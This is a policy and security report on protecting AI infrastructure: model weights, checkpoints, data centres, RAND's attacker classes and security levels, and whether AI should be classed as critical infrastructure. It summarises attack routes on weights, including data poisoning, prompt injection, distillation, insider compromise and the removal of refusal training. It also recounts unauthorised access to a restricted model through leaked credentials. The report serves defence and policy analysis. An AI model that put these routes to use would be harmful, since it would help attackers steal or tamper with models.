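# Securing AI infrastructure as a priority for AI resilience: which attack surfaces matter most

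## What AI infrastructure consists of, and how its security is graded

AI infrastructure is the chips, data centres, software and people that companies rely on to train AI models and run them for users. Securing it means keeping attackers from stealing a model, altering it or shutting it down. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, because they cost the most to build and could do the most damage in the wrong hands. Infrastructure security matters for AI resilience (society's ability to withstand, limit and recover from harm involving AI) whenever a theft or an outage hurts people outside the company that suffered it.

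Security engineers divide the harm an attacker can do into three kinds. Confidentiality is lost when someone reads or copies what should have stayed secret, integrity when someone changes a system's contents without permission, and availability when the system no longer serves the people who rely on it. A single break-in can cause all three, but each needs different defences. For example, encryption keeps a thief from reading a stolen file but does not keep a system running through a power cut.

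### From training to the user

Developers of the most capable closed models publish little about how they build them, so an openly documented model is easier to follow. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the whole development of a family of six models released by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has about 379 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The models are open-weight, meaning anyone may download their weights, so an attacker has no need to steal them. But closed models go through much the same steps, and at each one an attacker could find something to steal, alter or stop.

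Training starts from data. The K2 Team published 21.6 terabytes of it for the model family, a mixture of web text, mathematics, code and machine-written material. The team trained the largest model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on 15.1 trillion tokens, then on about 1.9 trillion more that it had chosen more carefully. Much text of this kind comes from the public web, so protecting it from tampering often matters more than keeping it secret. In an attack known as data poisoning, an attacker can plant material in the training set that teaches the model a behaviour its makers never wanted.

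The computing happens in a data centre, on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic that neural networks need. Most are graphics processors from Nvidia, which has about 92 per cent of the accelerator market according to *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026). Each accelerator has its own fast memory. One kind of link joins the accelerators to the main processor inside a server, another joins accelerators within a rack, and a network joins the racks. Banks of storage hold the data and the results, and everything depends on electricity and cooling. Cutting the power stops a training run at once and is easy to notice, but less obvious interference may be worse. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, warned of covert sabotage that at first causes only a gradual loss of performance while it uses up the developer's resources.

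Algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make training or running models more effective, are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how developers could protect them. Some run to tens of thousands of lines of code, while others fit into a few sentences that a researcher could let slip at a party. A thief who learns one still needs chips, data and engineers to profit from it.

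Training produces a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model at one moment. A checkpoint consists mainly of the model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Engineers use the term strictly. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), for example, uses it to mean one exact version, so a compressed copy does not count as the same checkpoint.

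Training a model usually produces many checkpoints. The K2 Team took the last checkpoint from the main training of its largest model and trained five specialist versions from it (for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions). It then merged them into one and refined the result on example answers. Its release includes 68 checkpoints of that model alone. A company that wanted to keep such a model secret would have to guard every late checkpoint, since a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server is nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. Someone who alters the final checkpoint also alters every copy the company later makes from it. If someone deletes it, the developer loses all the training done since the last surviving checkpoint.

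The finished model then goes to the machines that will do inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. Serving users takes machines in many places, and developers rent much of that capacity. Anthropic, for example, spreads its computing across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and other providers, as an analyst pointed out in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. According to Jain and colleagues, the developer usually controls the serving software and the virtual machine around it, while the cloud company owns the servers, the links between chips and the network switches. When the service starts, the server loads the weights into the accelerators' memory, where they stay unencrypted and unchanged through what may be millions of requests. The model is therefore most exposed at about the time it enters service, since during training its parameters change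 constantly and remain on a few closely managed clusters.

A thief at this stage might read the memory directly, intercept data on the links, or infer secrets through a side channel, which is unintended leakage such as power use or timing. Confidential computing protects against some of these attacks by using hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated even while a program is using it. Jain and colleagues estimated that it adds roughly 10 to 20 per cent in delay, and wrote in mid-2026 that most inference ran without it. The corresponding tool for integrity is attestation, which is cryptographic evidence that a machine is running the approved hardware, firmware, software and weights. Without it, a developer has to trust that a rented server is running the right version.

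Users see almost none of this infrastructure. They type into an app, or their own software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and they get an answer back while the weights stay on the server. A few customers run a model on their own premises, which puts a copy in a building the developer does not control. An attacker normally cannot take the weights through the app or API, but can collect answers in bulk and train another model on them. This practice, called distillation, transfers part of the stronger model's ability. Other users' conversations are also worth stealing. An intruder in the software between the user and the model could change requests or answers, and a flood of traffic can make the service unreachable.

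The deployment pipeline is the software, services and people that carry a model from training to its users. The attack surface is all the points where an attacker could try to get in or interfere, and it grows with every extra copy, supplier and employee account.

### How large the weights are

The size of a weights file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. One trillion parameters at one byte each make one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive and takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

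Real files bear this out, with some variation in the bytes. The largest K2-Horizon model uses two per parameter, so 379 billion parameters make a file of 758 gigabytes. Kimi K2, an unrelated open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has one trillion parameters, and Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured its repository at 958.52 gigabytes, close to one byte each. Its successor Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. At the same rate the file would have reached 2.8 terabytes, but Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gave the download as 1.56. The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, explains the difference: the company trained the model to work with weights stored in four bits, or half a byte. (Half a byte each would come to 1.4 terabytes. The rest is presumably scaling factors and parts kept at higher precision.)

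The parameter count therefore nearly tripled from one Kimi model to the next, while the file grew by a factor of about 1.6. Compression makes exfiltration, the moving of stolen data out of the system that holds it, easier because a smaller file takes less time to move and is harder to notice. It is hard to know whether the closed frontier models follow the same pattern, since their developers do not publish the sizes.

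### RAND's attackers and security levels

The scale commonly used to grade protection comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues published by the American research organisation RAND (2024). The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They first defined five classes of attacker, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by what a single operation has at its disposal.

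| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation | What the attacker starts with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person of limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunist | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; an insider has far less of this, but already has access |
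| OC4 | Leading state-backed group on a standard operation | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5 | One of the most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 specialists with knowledge years ahead of the public, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades |

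The classes are thresholds on a continuum, and attackers in each class can do everything that those in lower classes can. The classes' budgets probably understate the gap between criminals and states. As RAND noted, a state can reuse an attack it has already paid to develop at little extra cost, so ten million dollars buys an intelligence agency much more than it would buy a gang.

The five security levels correspond to the five classes. A system at SL1 can likely defeat an OC1 operation, a system at SL2 can likely defeat most OC2 operations, and so on. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. To build the levels, the researchers listed 38 attack vectors, or specific routes of attack, and asked experts how feasible each was for each class. They then assigned each measure against an attack to the lowest level whose corresponding class could plausibly carry out that attack,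 and adjusted the result over several rounds of expert comment.

SL1 mostly requires using standard products properly, including multifactor authentication, so that a stolen password isn't enough to open an account. Among many other measures, SL2 adds a requirement to keep weights on servers and off local devices such as laptops. But Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers at AI developers still sometimes had weights on their laptops.

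From SL3 upwards, the defender has to assume that the attacker may already be inside. Authorised staff can therefore work with the weights, for example to run experiments, only through software that makes copying them difficult. SL4 does not rely on software alone for the most critical points. One of its measures is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte would take more than eleven days to get out, and someone might notice in that time. SL5 puts the weights, except those in production use, on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND's researchers judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

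The higher levels also call for independent layers of security, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, on the assumption that some defences will fail. These layers do not make up for a missing defence elsewhere. If a company has excellent encryption but leaves one spare copy of the weights unguarded, an attacker can steal the weights from that copy.

A security level gives less assurance than its number might suggest. SL1 to SL4 are defined by what a system can "likely" thwart, and SL5 only by what it "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart. Repeated attacks also make a breach more likely. If a system defeats nine in ten operations of some class, and the attempts are independent, attackers have a better than even chance of at least one success after seven attempts. RAND credits the top cyber powers with the ability to run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, across all their targets. The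 experts agreed closely on what belongs in SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on fundamentals at the top. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The lower levels are therefore fairly firm, while SL4 and SL5 are better read as informed proposals.

### What the levels do not grade

In a May statement on the study, RAND (2024) described the levels as guidelines that should not be treated as requirements or as part of a compliance regime. No organization certifies that a company meets SL3, so a developer that claims a level is relying on its own interpretation of the guidelines.

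The larger limit is that RAND's researchers considered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. They called integrity and availability important but left both out, and they excluded data poisoning from their attack vectors because it seldom helps anyone steal a model. A high security level therefore doesn't guarantee protection against sabotage or tampering. Some of the measures still help. SL1 includes backup tools, and SL3 includes frequent comparison of systems against a known good configuration, which would catch some kinds of tampering. SL5, however, could make outages longer, because staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault in production.

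RAND's later work has filled some of the gaps. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added a separate set of five levels for algorithmic insights, matched to the same attacker classes, and pointed out that a company might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights. Like the earlier levels, these concern secrecy. The data centre design in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* is meant to protect both the confidentiality and the integrity of weights, algorithms and inference data, using strict partitions and one-way data links. Its limited connectivity and fixed software rule it out for most commercial services.

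The table below shows how the three kinds of harm apply to the main assets along the chain. It includes staff access because a valid account can let an attacker reach all the other assets. RAND's two scales directly grade only the first two entries in the "stolen" column.

| Asset | Stolen (confidentiality) | Altered (integrity) | Stopped (availability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A thief runs the model free of the developer's restrictions | Hidden behaviour passes into every later copy | Loss of the checkpoints halts the service and forces retraining |
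| Algorithmic insights | A rival uses the methods to build its own models | Falsified results or code send research the wrong way | Loss of records or key people delays the next model |
| Data | Training sets or users' conversations leak | Poisoned text teaches the model unwanted behaviour | Training cannot start or resume |
| Chips and facilities | An intruder reads weights from memory or from the links between chips | Doctored chips or firmware compute wrongly or open a way in | A power, cooling or supply failure shuts machines down |
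| Software | Source code reveals methods and weak points | A malicious update changes what users receive | A sabotaged update takes the service offline |
| Staff access | An insider or impostor copies files | The same person changes data, code or weights under a valid account | The same person deletes systems or locks colleagues out |

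## Whether AI infrastructure is a resilience problem of its own

Most companies pay for their own cybersecurity, and governments largely let them decide how much to buy. People who want to treat AI infrastructure differently argue that a developer bears only part of the harm from a breach and that its attackers include states. They add that many sectors now depend on the same few AI providers, and that security is cheapest to add while data centres are being built. Sceptics reply that most of this is ordinary cybersecurity, and that preventing theft isn't what "resilience" means. If the sceptics are right, developers can pay for their own defences, and public and charitable money for AI resilience would do more good elsewhere.

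### Who bears the cost of a breach

The economic argument appears in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich wrote in September 2025 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. When attackers break into a private company, some of the damage is to national security and the company's competitors. The company does not pay for that damage, so it will probably spend too little on preventing break-ins.

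The shortfall should appear in security measures that cost more than they are worth to the developer but less than they are worth to society, including the developer. A measure's worth is the reduction in the probability of a breach multiplied by the losses a breach would cause. To take invented figures, suppose a breach would cost the developer $2 billion and everyone else $8 billion, and a measure would cut its probability by two percentage points. The measure is then worth $40 million to the developer and $200 million to society. The developer will buy it unprompted at $30 million, and nobody should buy it at $300 million. At $100 million, society would gain from the measure, but the developer would lose money by buying it.

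The argument therefore holds even if developers are careful. They have good reason to buy the cheap measures, so the gap should appear in the expensive ones, which tend to be those that would hinder a state attacker. The argument also establishes only the direction of the error, because its size depends on *E*. Estimating *E* is very hard, since it requires predicting what a thief would do with a model or how badly an outage would hurt customers.

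One case in the IAPS report concerns sharing information rather than spending. OpenAI suffered a significant breach in 2023 and chose not to notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker was acting alone and had no link to a foreign government. That judgement may well have been correct, but other developers could have learned from the details, and a company has little commercial reason to consider how its rivals would benefit.

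Developers share the benefit of keeping a capability out of a rival state's hands, which weakens the case for light regulation. If five companies have similar models, a spy needs to steal from only the worst defended. A company that spends far more than the others slows itself down and may protect little beyond its own trade secrets. Advocates of light regulation argue that AI companies need no onerous rules because they already want to avoid both Chinese dominance and technical catastrophes, a view that an essay in War on the Rocks (2025) describes and rejects. The argument has some merit, since a developer whose main asset is its model has a large *L*.

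*The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, grants that developers have commercial reasons to guard against competitors, criminals and dishonest staff, but says this protection "stops at the firm's perimeter." Liability rules could in principle extend it by making the company pay part of *E*. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) recommends liability, insurance, transparency and government purchasing rules for this purpose, although it focuses more on misuse and misbehaving models than on theft. RAND has warned, however, that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms.

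State attackers make the problem harder, because a company can spend its full share on security and still lose to an attacker in RAND's top class. IAPS says Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed inside critical American networks undetected for months or years. It also concedes that foreign actors frequently breach high-security government systems, which is a reason to doubt that government involvement would be enough. A government's clearest advantage over a company is probably its knowledge of the attackers, which it can share without taking over the company's security.

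### Many sectors, few providers

A failure at an AI provider can spread in two ways. An outage can cut off every customer, or someone can tamper with a model or its software and pass the fault on to everything that relies on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that both dangers are unusually large because a handful of companies build the foundation models (general-purpose models that others adapt) and train them on overlapping data. Even without an attacker, the same weakness could appear in many places at once.

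The evidence that people use AI widely is stronger than the evidence that they can't do without it. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a 2024 survey in which 64 per cent of federal employees, and 51 per cent of state and local ones, used AI applications daily or several times a week. An office worker whose chatbot fails for a day mostly works more slowly. Some of the group's other examples are older machine-learning systems, such as the fraud detection that banks have used for more than a decade, which a bank can run without any frontier developer. In a 2025 study that the group cites in a footnote, 60 per cent of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for businesses, but only 5 per cent had put one into production. Adoption has grown since then. The military examples, including the use of AI for real-time targeting in American operations in Iran, suggest a deeper dependence.

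Tampering has already come close to spreading widely. In July 2025, according to the same report, an attacker placed malicious instructions in the official version of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because of a syntax error. The attacker altered ordinary software around a model, not the model itself, so the incident is more evidence about how AI products reach their users than about AI itself.

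There has also been a physical attack. In March 2026 drones hit two Amazon Web Services sites in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation attributes the attack on the Emirati sites to Iran. Amazon's cloud serves customers of every kind, so the strikes would have been serious even without AI, but AI adds to the services such an attack can interrupt.

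Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, stress that AI and other infrastructure depend on each other. AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications, and the operators of those systems increasingly use AI to run them. A power failure could therefore disable an AI tool that the grid operator would have used to restore power. The harm from an AI failure depends on where the customer uses the model. In their comparison, a failure at a bank might mean an unneeded fraud alert, but a failure in a utility's control system could cut off power or water. Customers can therefore provide part of the remedy by keeping a second supplier or staff who know how to work by hand. Pendleton and colleagues expect this to become harder as AI displaces the people who could have stepped in.

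Protecting against outages can also conflict with protecting against theft. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for more data centres to provide redundancy. That would help after a strike or a power cut, but if each new site holds a copy of the model weights, thieves have more places to steal them from.

### Building security in during the boom

According to IAPS, American data centre operators raised spending on physical assets by 40 per cent between 2022 and 2024, and by 2025 they planned to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Security features are simpler and cheaper to include at the start, and some are impossible to add later. Pendleton and colleagues compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. Utilities have struggled with the resulting cyber threats ever since.

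This argument is about when to protect something that is already worth protecting. Operators can update software at any time and will replace their chips long before the building wears out, but they can't easily move walls, cable routes or power rooms. The case for acting now is therefore strongest for measures such as shielding and the physical separation of networks.

Builders who accept the argument still need to know what to build. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported in July 2026 that there were still no established standards specifically for the security of AI data centres.

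### What is peculiar to AI and what is merely valuable

Guo and Tomlinson's draft also provides a fair test of the claim that securing AI infrastructure is ordinary cybersecurity. NIST had already analysed the threats to high-performance computing, the supercomputers that scientists use for simulations, and Guo and Tomlinson look for threats that AI data centres add. They find that many of the old threats carry over and some new ones appear. According to SecurityWeek, the security company Lava Labs similarly found that traditional and AI data centres face largely the same risks, but that AI changes how easily attackers can exploit them and how far the damage spreads.

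The table sets the main threats beside older equivalents.

| Threat | Older equivalent | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Theft of source code or designs | One set of files is close to a working product, but its size makes it harder to move unnoticed |
| Distillation | Reverse engineering | The attacker can be a paying customer whose individual requests look normal |
| Data poisoning | Malicious code in a software component | The change ends up in learned numbers, which no reviewer can read line by line |
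| Prompt injection (hostile text that overrides a model's instructions) | Malicious input to a website or database | The model has to read untrusted text to do its job, which makes access hard to control |
| Doctored firmware, dishonest staff, loss of power | The same threats in any data centre | Mostly scale: one failed machine can halt a training run that lasts weeks |

Only the middle rows describe attacks that a good conventional security team would find unfamiliar. Weights are different mainly because they are so valuable. Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* bases its threat model on the value of weights, algorithms and training data, which attracts capable states. But chip designers and arms manufacturers also own things that states want to steal. The one technical peculiarity of weights helps the defender. IAPS notes that nobody can memorise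 a terabyte file or pass it on in conversation, as they could with an idea.

The sceptics are therefore mostly right about the technology, but they conclude too much from it. Knowing whether a threat is peculiar to AI helps a company choose specialists and tools, but is little help in judging how much harm outsiders would suffer. Guo and Tomlinson count tampering with firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls hardware, among the most significant threats to AI data centres, and that problem is decades old. A power cut is also an ordinary threat, yet it could be worse than a theft for a hospital that relies on a model.

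### Whether stopping a theft counts as resilience

People who fund work on AI resilience disagree about what it covers. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks*, written for philanthropists, describes three layers of defence. Prevention makes it less likely that anyone deploys a dangerous AI system. Response keeps the resulting catastrophe from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from threatening humanity's long-term future. Protecting model weights looks like prevention under this scheme, so a donor funding resilience would leave it out.

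The boundary is less clear for a model already in service, because a thief who copies it creates a second deployment that the developer doesn't control. Founders Pledge lists robust shutdown mechanisms among its resilience measures, but these work only on copies that somebody can find and reach, so a later shutdown depends partly on keeping the weights secure. The definition hardly matters for sabotage and outages, since restoring a service from a clean checkpoint is recovery by any definition.

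Theft does favour the narrower definition in one respect, because nobody can undo it. A company can restore a deleted or altered checkpoint from a backup, but it can't take back a stolen copy. Recovery then means defending against whatever the thief might do with the model.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has put its money mostly on defences of that sort. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, set out the Foundation's programme in June 2026, when it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. It has four initial areas:

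- bio-resilience, to help prevent engineered pandemics
- cyber-resilience, to protect the world's critical systems
- AI model safety, to keep people in control of the models they create
- AI's impact on young people.

The security of AI infrastructure is not an area of its own. Zaremba's definition would have room for it, since he describes AI resilience as the whole ecosystem needed to mitigate AI's risks, and his historical examples include fire-resistant materials and insulated wires, which prevent harm. So the omission seems to reflect priorities more than the meaning of a word. Within cyber-resilience, Zaremba expects to focus significant resources on organisations with less money, because many large companies can spend heavily on securing their own systems. (He also mentions preparing for novel security challenges from artificial general intelligence, which could bring some infrastructure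 work back in.)

Zaremba's reasoning is about what large companies can afford, and the market-failure argument is about what they will choose to buy, so both can be true. The Foundation's choice is still sensible for a grant-maker. A grant for a rich developer's defences might replace money that the developer would have spent anyway, while a small water utility may have spent nothing without one. Broad defences against pandemics also help whether the attacker used a stolen model, an open-weight one or none at all. The reasoning is weaker for goods that the whole industry would share, such as a security standard or research on chips that leak fewer secrets, because a developer that paid for these would be paying for its rivals too. These shared goods make up most of what IAPS recommends, and they are the part of infrastructure security where outside money would be least likely to replace a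 company's own.

Other organisations use "resilience" differently. *Navigating the uncharted*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, locates the greatest risks in how people deploy and adopt AI, and RAND's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) says countries should prepare for "normal AI accidents." On both views, infrastructure is a resilience problem when its failure hurts the people who rely on it. *From Code to Concrete* (Kolasky) argues that the systems behind AI need resilience as urgently as society needs defences against AI. That seems right for outages, or soon will be. For theft, whether we call it a resilience problem matters less than how much harm the stolen model could do.

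### External harm carries the case

An incident at an AI company is a resilience problem if it harms people outside the company, whether the cause is a foreign state, a criminal gang or a storm. If a state stole a model and the only result was that the developer lost sales, the loss would fall on shareholders, as it does when spies steal a carmaker's designs. That theft would not be a resilience problem, even though the attacker was far stronger than the victim.

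Dependence on a few providers is one way that harm reaches outsiders, since it lets an outage or spreading tampering affect many of them at once. It has almost nothing to do with theft, because the service keeps running while someone copies the weights. Theft harms outsiders when the thief misuses the model, and how much harm this adds depends on whether the thief could have obtained a nearly equivalent model elsewhere. Someone could therefore reasonably conclude that AI outages are a public concern and stolen weights are not, or the reverse.

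The involvement of states mainly affects which remedy is needed. Liability or insurance might be enough against criminals, since either would make a company bear more of the losses that a breach causes others. But a stronger incentive alone will not enable a company to match an intelligence service, so against states developers also need threat intelligence and shared research.

### The debate over critical-infrastructure status

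In the United States, the argument has become a dispute over whether AI should be legally classed as critical infrastructure. The law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. That wording fits an outage much better than a theft, because a model still works after its weights are stolen. AI is not among the 16 critical infrastructure sectors the government recognises.

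The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which coordinates federal protection of critical infrastructure sectors, has proposed four tests for adding a new one. The candidate must be a coherent group of assets that provides common functions. Its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must fail to manage its risks, and it must benefit from the coordination that designation brings. Americans for Responsible Innovation believes AI passes all four. It wants the president to designate AI as a sector, appoint a lead agency and bring AI companies under federal incident-reporting rules. Designated sectors also get federal help, often free, including incident response and real-time threat intelligence, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*.

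In 2024 the White House declined to add space systems or the bioeconomy to the list of critical infrastructure sectors. Officials said that the risks to the bioeconomy were not unique enough, and that space was already so embedded in other sectors that a separate one made no sense. Americans for Responsible Innovation responds that AI has distinctive threats and no adequate regulator. This addresses the bioeconomy precedent fairly well but not the space precedent, because the group's own case rests on AI being part of every other sector, which is very close to the reason officials gave for rejecting space.

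Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, nevertheless told a House subcommittee hearing in April 2026 that AI data centres should be designated critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Data Centers, Satellites Could Gain Critical Infrastructure Label*. Two former officials who spoke to CyberScoop expected at least the leading AI companies or models to receive the designation eventually, but both had doubts about how it would work. Matt Hayden, formerly of the Department of Homeland Security, predicted a turf war over which agency would lead. Bob Kolasky, a co-author of *Load-Bearing* who once ran CISA's risk management centre, said that the existing 16 sectors were "all over the place" in how they functioned.

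Good evidence supports Kolasky's complaint. The Office of Senator Warner (2026) has pointed out that agencies are supposed to update each sector's cybersecurity plan every two years, but some plans have gone more than a decade without an update. A critic quoted in ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026) warned that a label without working coordination would trade "substance for ceremony."

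CISA, which Americans for Responsible Innovation wants as the lead agency, lost roughly a third of its staff in the first year of the second Trump administration. MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans’ Way of Life at Risk* reported that in September 2026 at least 250 prospective employees were awaiting the final steps of hiring. The White House then left the agency out of its new AI task force, and experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could therefore struggle to work with infrastructure operators. A smaller step would be to add the few largest AI providers to the information technology sector, which Hayden mentioned as a possible place for frontier models. This would avoid the fight over a seventeenth sector, and CISA's director can already add individual companies to existing sectors under ANCHOR-CI, a programme that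 the Department of Homeland Security introduced in July 2026.

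## The case for putting model weights first

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* focuses on the weights for two reasons. The weights are the product of everything that goes into training a model, so a thief gains a great deal by stealing them. A developer can also guard them more easily than the ideas or data behind them.

### What a thief gains

A model's weights are a set of files that cost a great deal to produce. RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival building an equivalent model from scratch would need money on that scale, along with chips, data and algorithmic insights. Someone who steals the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run the model. A skilled engineer might infer the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the model's layers, from the structure of the weights.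 RAND put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the estimated cost of training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

A stolen model whose weights fill a terabyte needs about that much accelerator memory to run at a useful speed. A home computer doesn't have that much, but a company or state could rent servers that do.

A stolen model also comes without most of its restrictions. The developer of a closed model can screen requests, keep logs, ban abusive users and withdraw the model, but these controls run on servers that the thief doesn't use. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of the weights, but a thief can remove much of it with further training.

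An incident from April 2026 illustrates the difference between stealing access to a model and stealing its weights. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos to selected partners because it believed the model could enable dangerous cyberattacks. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, members of a private Discord channel gained access on the day of the announcement. They used information from a data leak at the start-up Mercor and the credentials of a member who worked for Anthropic as a contractor, and reportedly did nothing worse than build simple websites. Anthropic can block that route by cancelling the contractor's credentials, but it would have had no way to revoke access if the group had copied the weights.

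### Why weights are easier to guard than ideas

Many researchers and engineers need to know a model's architecture, which is small enough that any of them could memorize and leak it. Training data often comes from the public web or commercial suppliers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. Weights are easier to protect because, as RAND pointed out, the people who work with them rarely need to read them. A researcher can prompt a model or order a fine-tuning run (further training on a smaller set of examples) through the copy-resistant software that SL3 calls for.

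Algorithmic insights have no such choke point. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that developers generally can't isolate an insight as a single digital artifact, because it exists in source code, documents, messages and people's expertise. A developer that splits its security budget evenly between weights and insights will therefore probably protect its weights better.

This advantage depends on keeping few copies. In 2024 RAND urged frontier developers to gather all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, give fewer people access and harden the software those people use to access the model. It also recommended insider-threat programmes, confidential computing and outside red teams (specialists who attack a system to find its weaknesses). None of these measures was in wide use, though RAND judged that developers could adopt them all within a year.

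RAND's experts disagreed about how tightly to restrict access to weights. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell sharply, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a large cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. Better interfaces would make this disagreement less important, because an employee who can use a model but can't copy it is a much smaller risk.

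Commercial success makes it harder to keep a model's weights in only a few places, because every data centre that serves the model needs its own copy. The claim that developers can do so is therefore much stronger for storage and research than for a public service.

### RAND's 38 routes to the weights

RAND sorted its 38 attack vectors into nine categories and asked experts how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed in a single operation. Scores run from 1 (a chance of up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), in steps of 20 percentage points. The table shows each vector's score for an amateur (OC1), a crime syndicate or insider (OC3), and one of the most capable states pursuing a top priority (OC5). A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has not yet found or fixed, and an air-gapped network has no connection to the outside.

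| Category | Attack vectors, with scores for amateur / syndicate or insider / top state |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Known flaws the victim has not patched 3/4/5; reported flaws without a full fix 2/3/5; single zero-days 1/4/5; a large stock of zero-days 1/2/5 |
| Compromising existing credentials | Deceiving staff 3/5/5; guessing or cracking passwords 2/3/4; using exposed credentials 3/4/5; widening access already gained 2/5/5 |
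| Undermining the access control system | Weak encryption or authentication 1/2/3; deliberate backdoors 1/1/2; flaws in its code 1/2/4; secret material that breaks a protocol 1/2/3 |
| Bypassing the main security system | Wrong configuration 2/3/3; less secure extra copies 2/3/5; less secure ways to log in 1/2/4 |
| AI-specific attacks | Existing flaws in the machine-learning software stack 1/4/5; tampering with that software's supply chain 1/4/5; prompts that trigger code 2/4/4; model extraction 1/1/3; distillation 1/2/3 |
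| Difficult access to data or networks | Reaching air-gapped networks 1/2/4; side channels 1/1/3; eavesdropping and wiretaps 1/2/5 |
| Unauthorised physical access | Reaching sensitive systems directly 1/3/4; planting portable devices 2/4/4; reaching devices kept elsewhere 1/3/5; evading physical access controls 1/1/5; defeating hardware protection 1/1/3; armed break-in 1/1/4; military takeover 1/1/2 |
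| Supply chain | Services and equipment 1/4/5; outside code and infrastructure in the codebase 1/4/5; vendors with access to information 1/2/4 |
| Human intelligence | Bribes and cooperation 1/4/5; extortion 1/4/5; placing a job candidate 1/1/5; leverage over the organisation 1/1/5; access the organisation approved 1/2/5 |

An amateur scores 1 on 28 of the 38 vectors, while a top state scores 5 on 20 of them and never scores 1. When it published the study, RAND gave the example of flaws in the machine-learning stack, the software that developers use to train and run models. An amateur has less than a 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting such a flaw, and a top state has more than an 80 per cent chance.

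On the same vector, a lone professional scores 2 and a crime syndicate scores 4, so half of the rise from 1 to 5 comes between those two classes. A developer that worried only about states would therefore underestimate criminals. The vectors that do separate states from everyone else are mostly physical or human, such as evading a building's access controls or getting an agent hired. Nine vectors in the table score 1 for every class below OC4, although the report's text gives the number as eight.

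The scores assume an average technology company with SL1 security, and RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights. A theft would usually need several such steps, so the scores are not the chance of losing the weights. If a theft took three independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of success, the whole operation would succeed about half the time. But the attacker can choose whichever routes look weakest, and a patient one can try again.

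The experts gave similar answers about the first four categories, which cover ordinary digital security. Their views on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence varied widely. They mostly agreed that nobody knew the answers for AI-specific attacks. The scores for a state in the lower half of the table are therefore less well supported than those for a criminal in the upper half.

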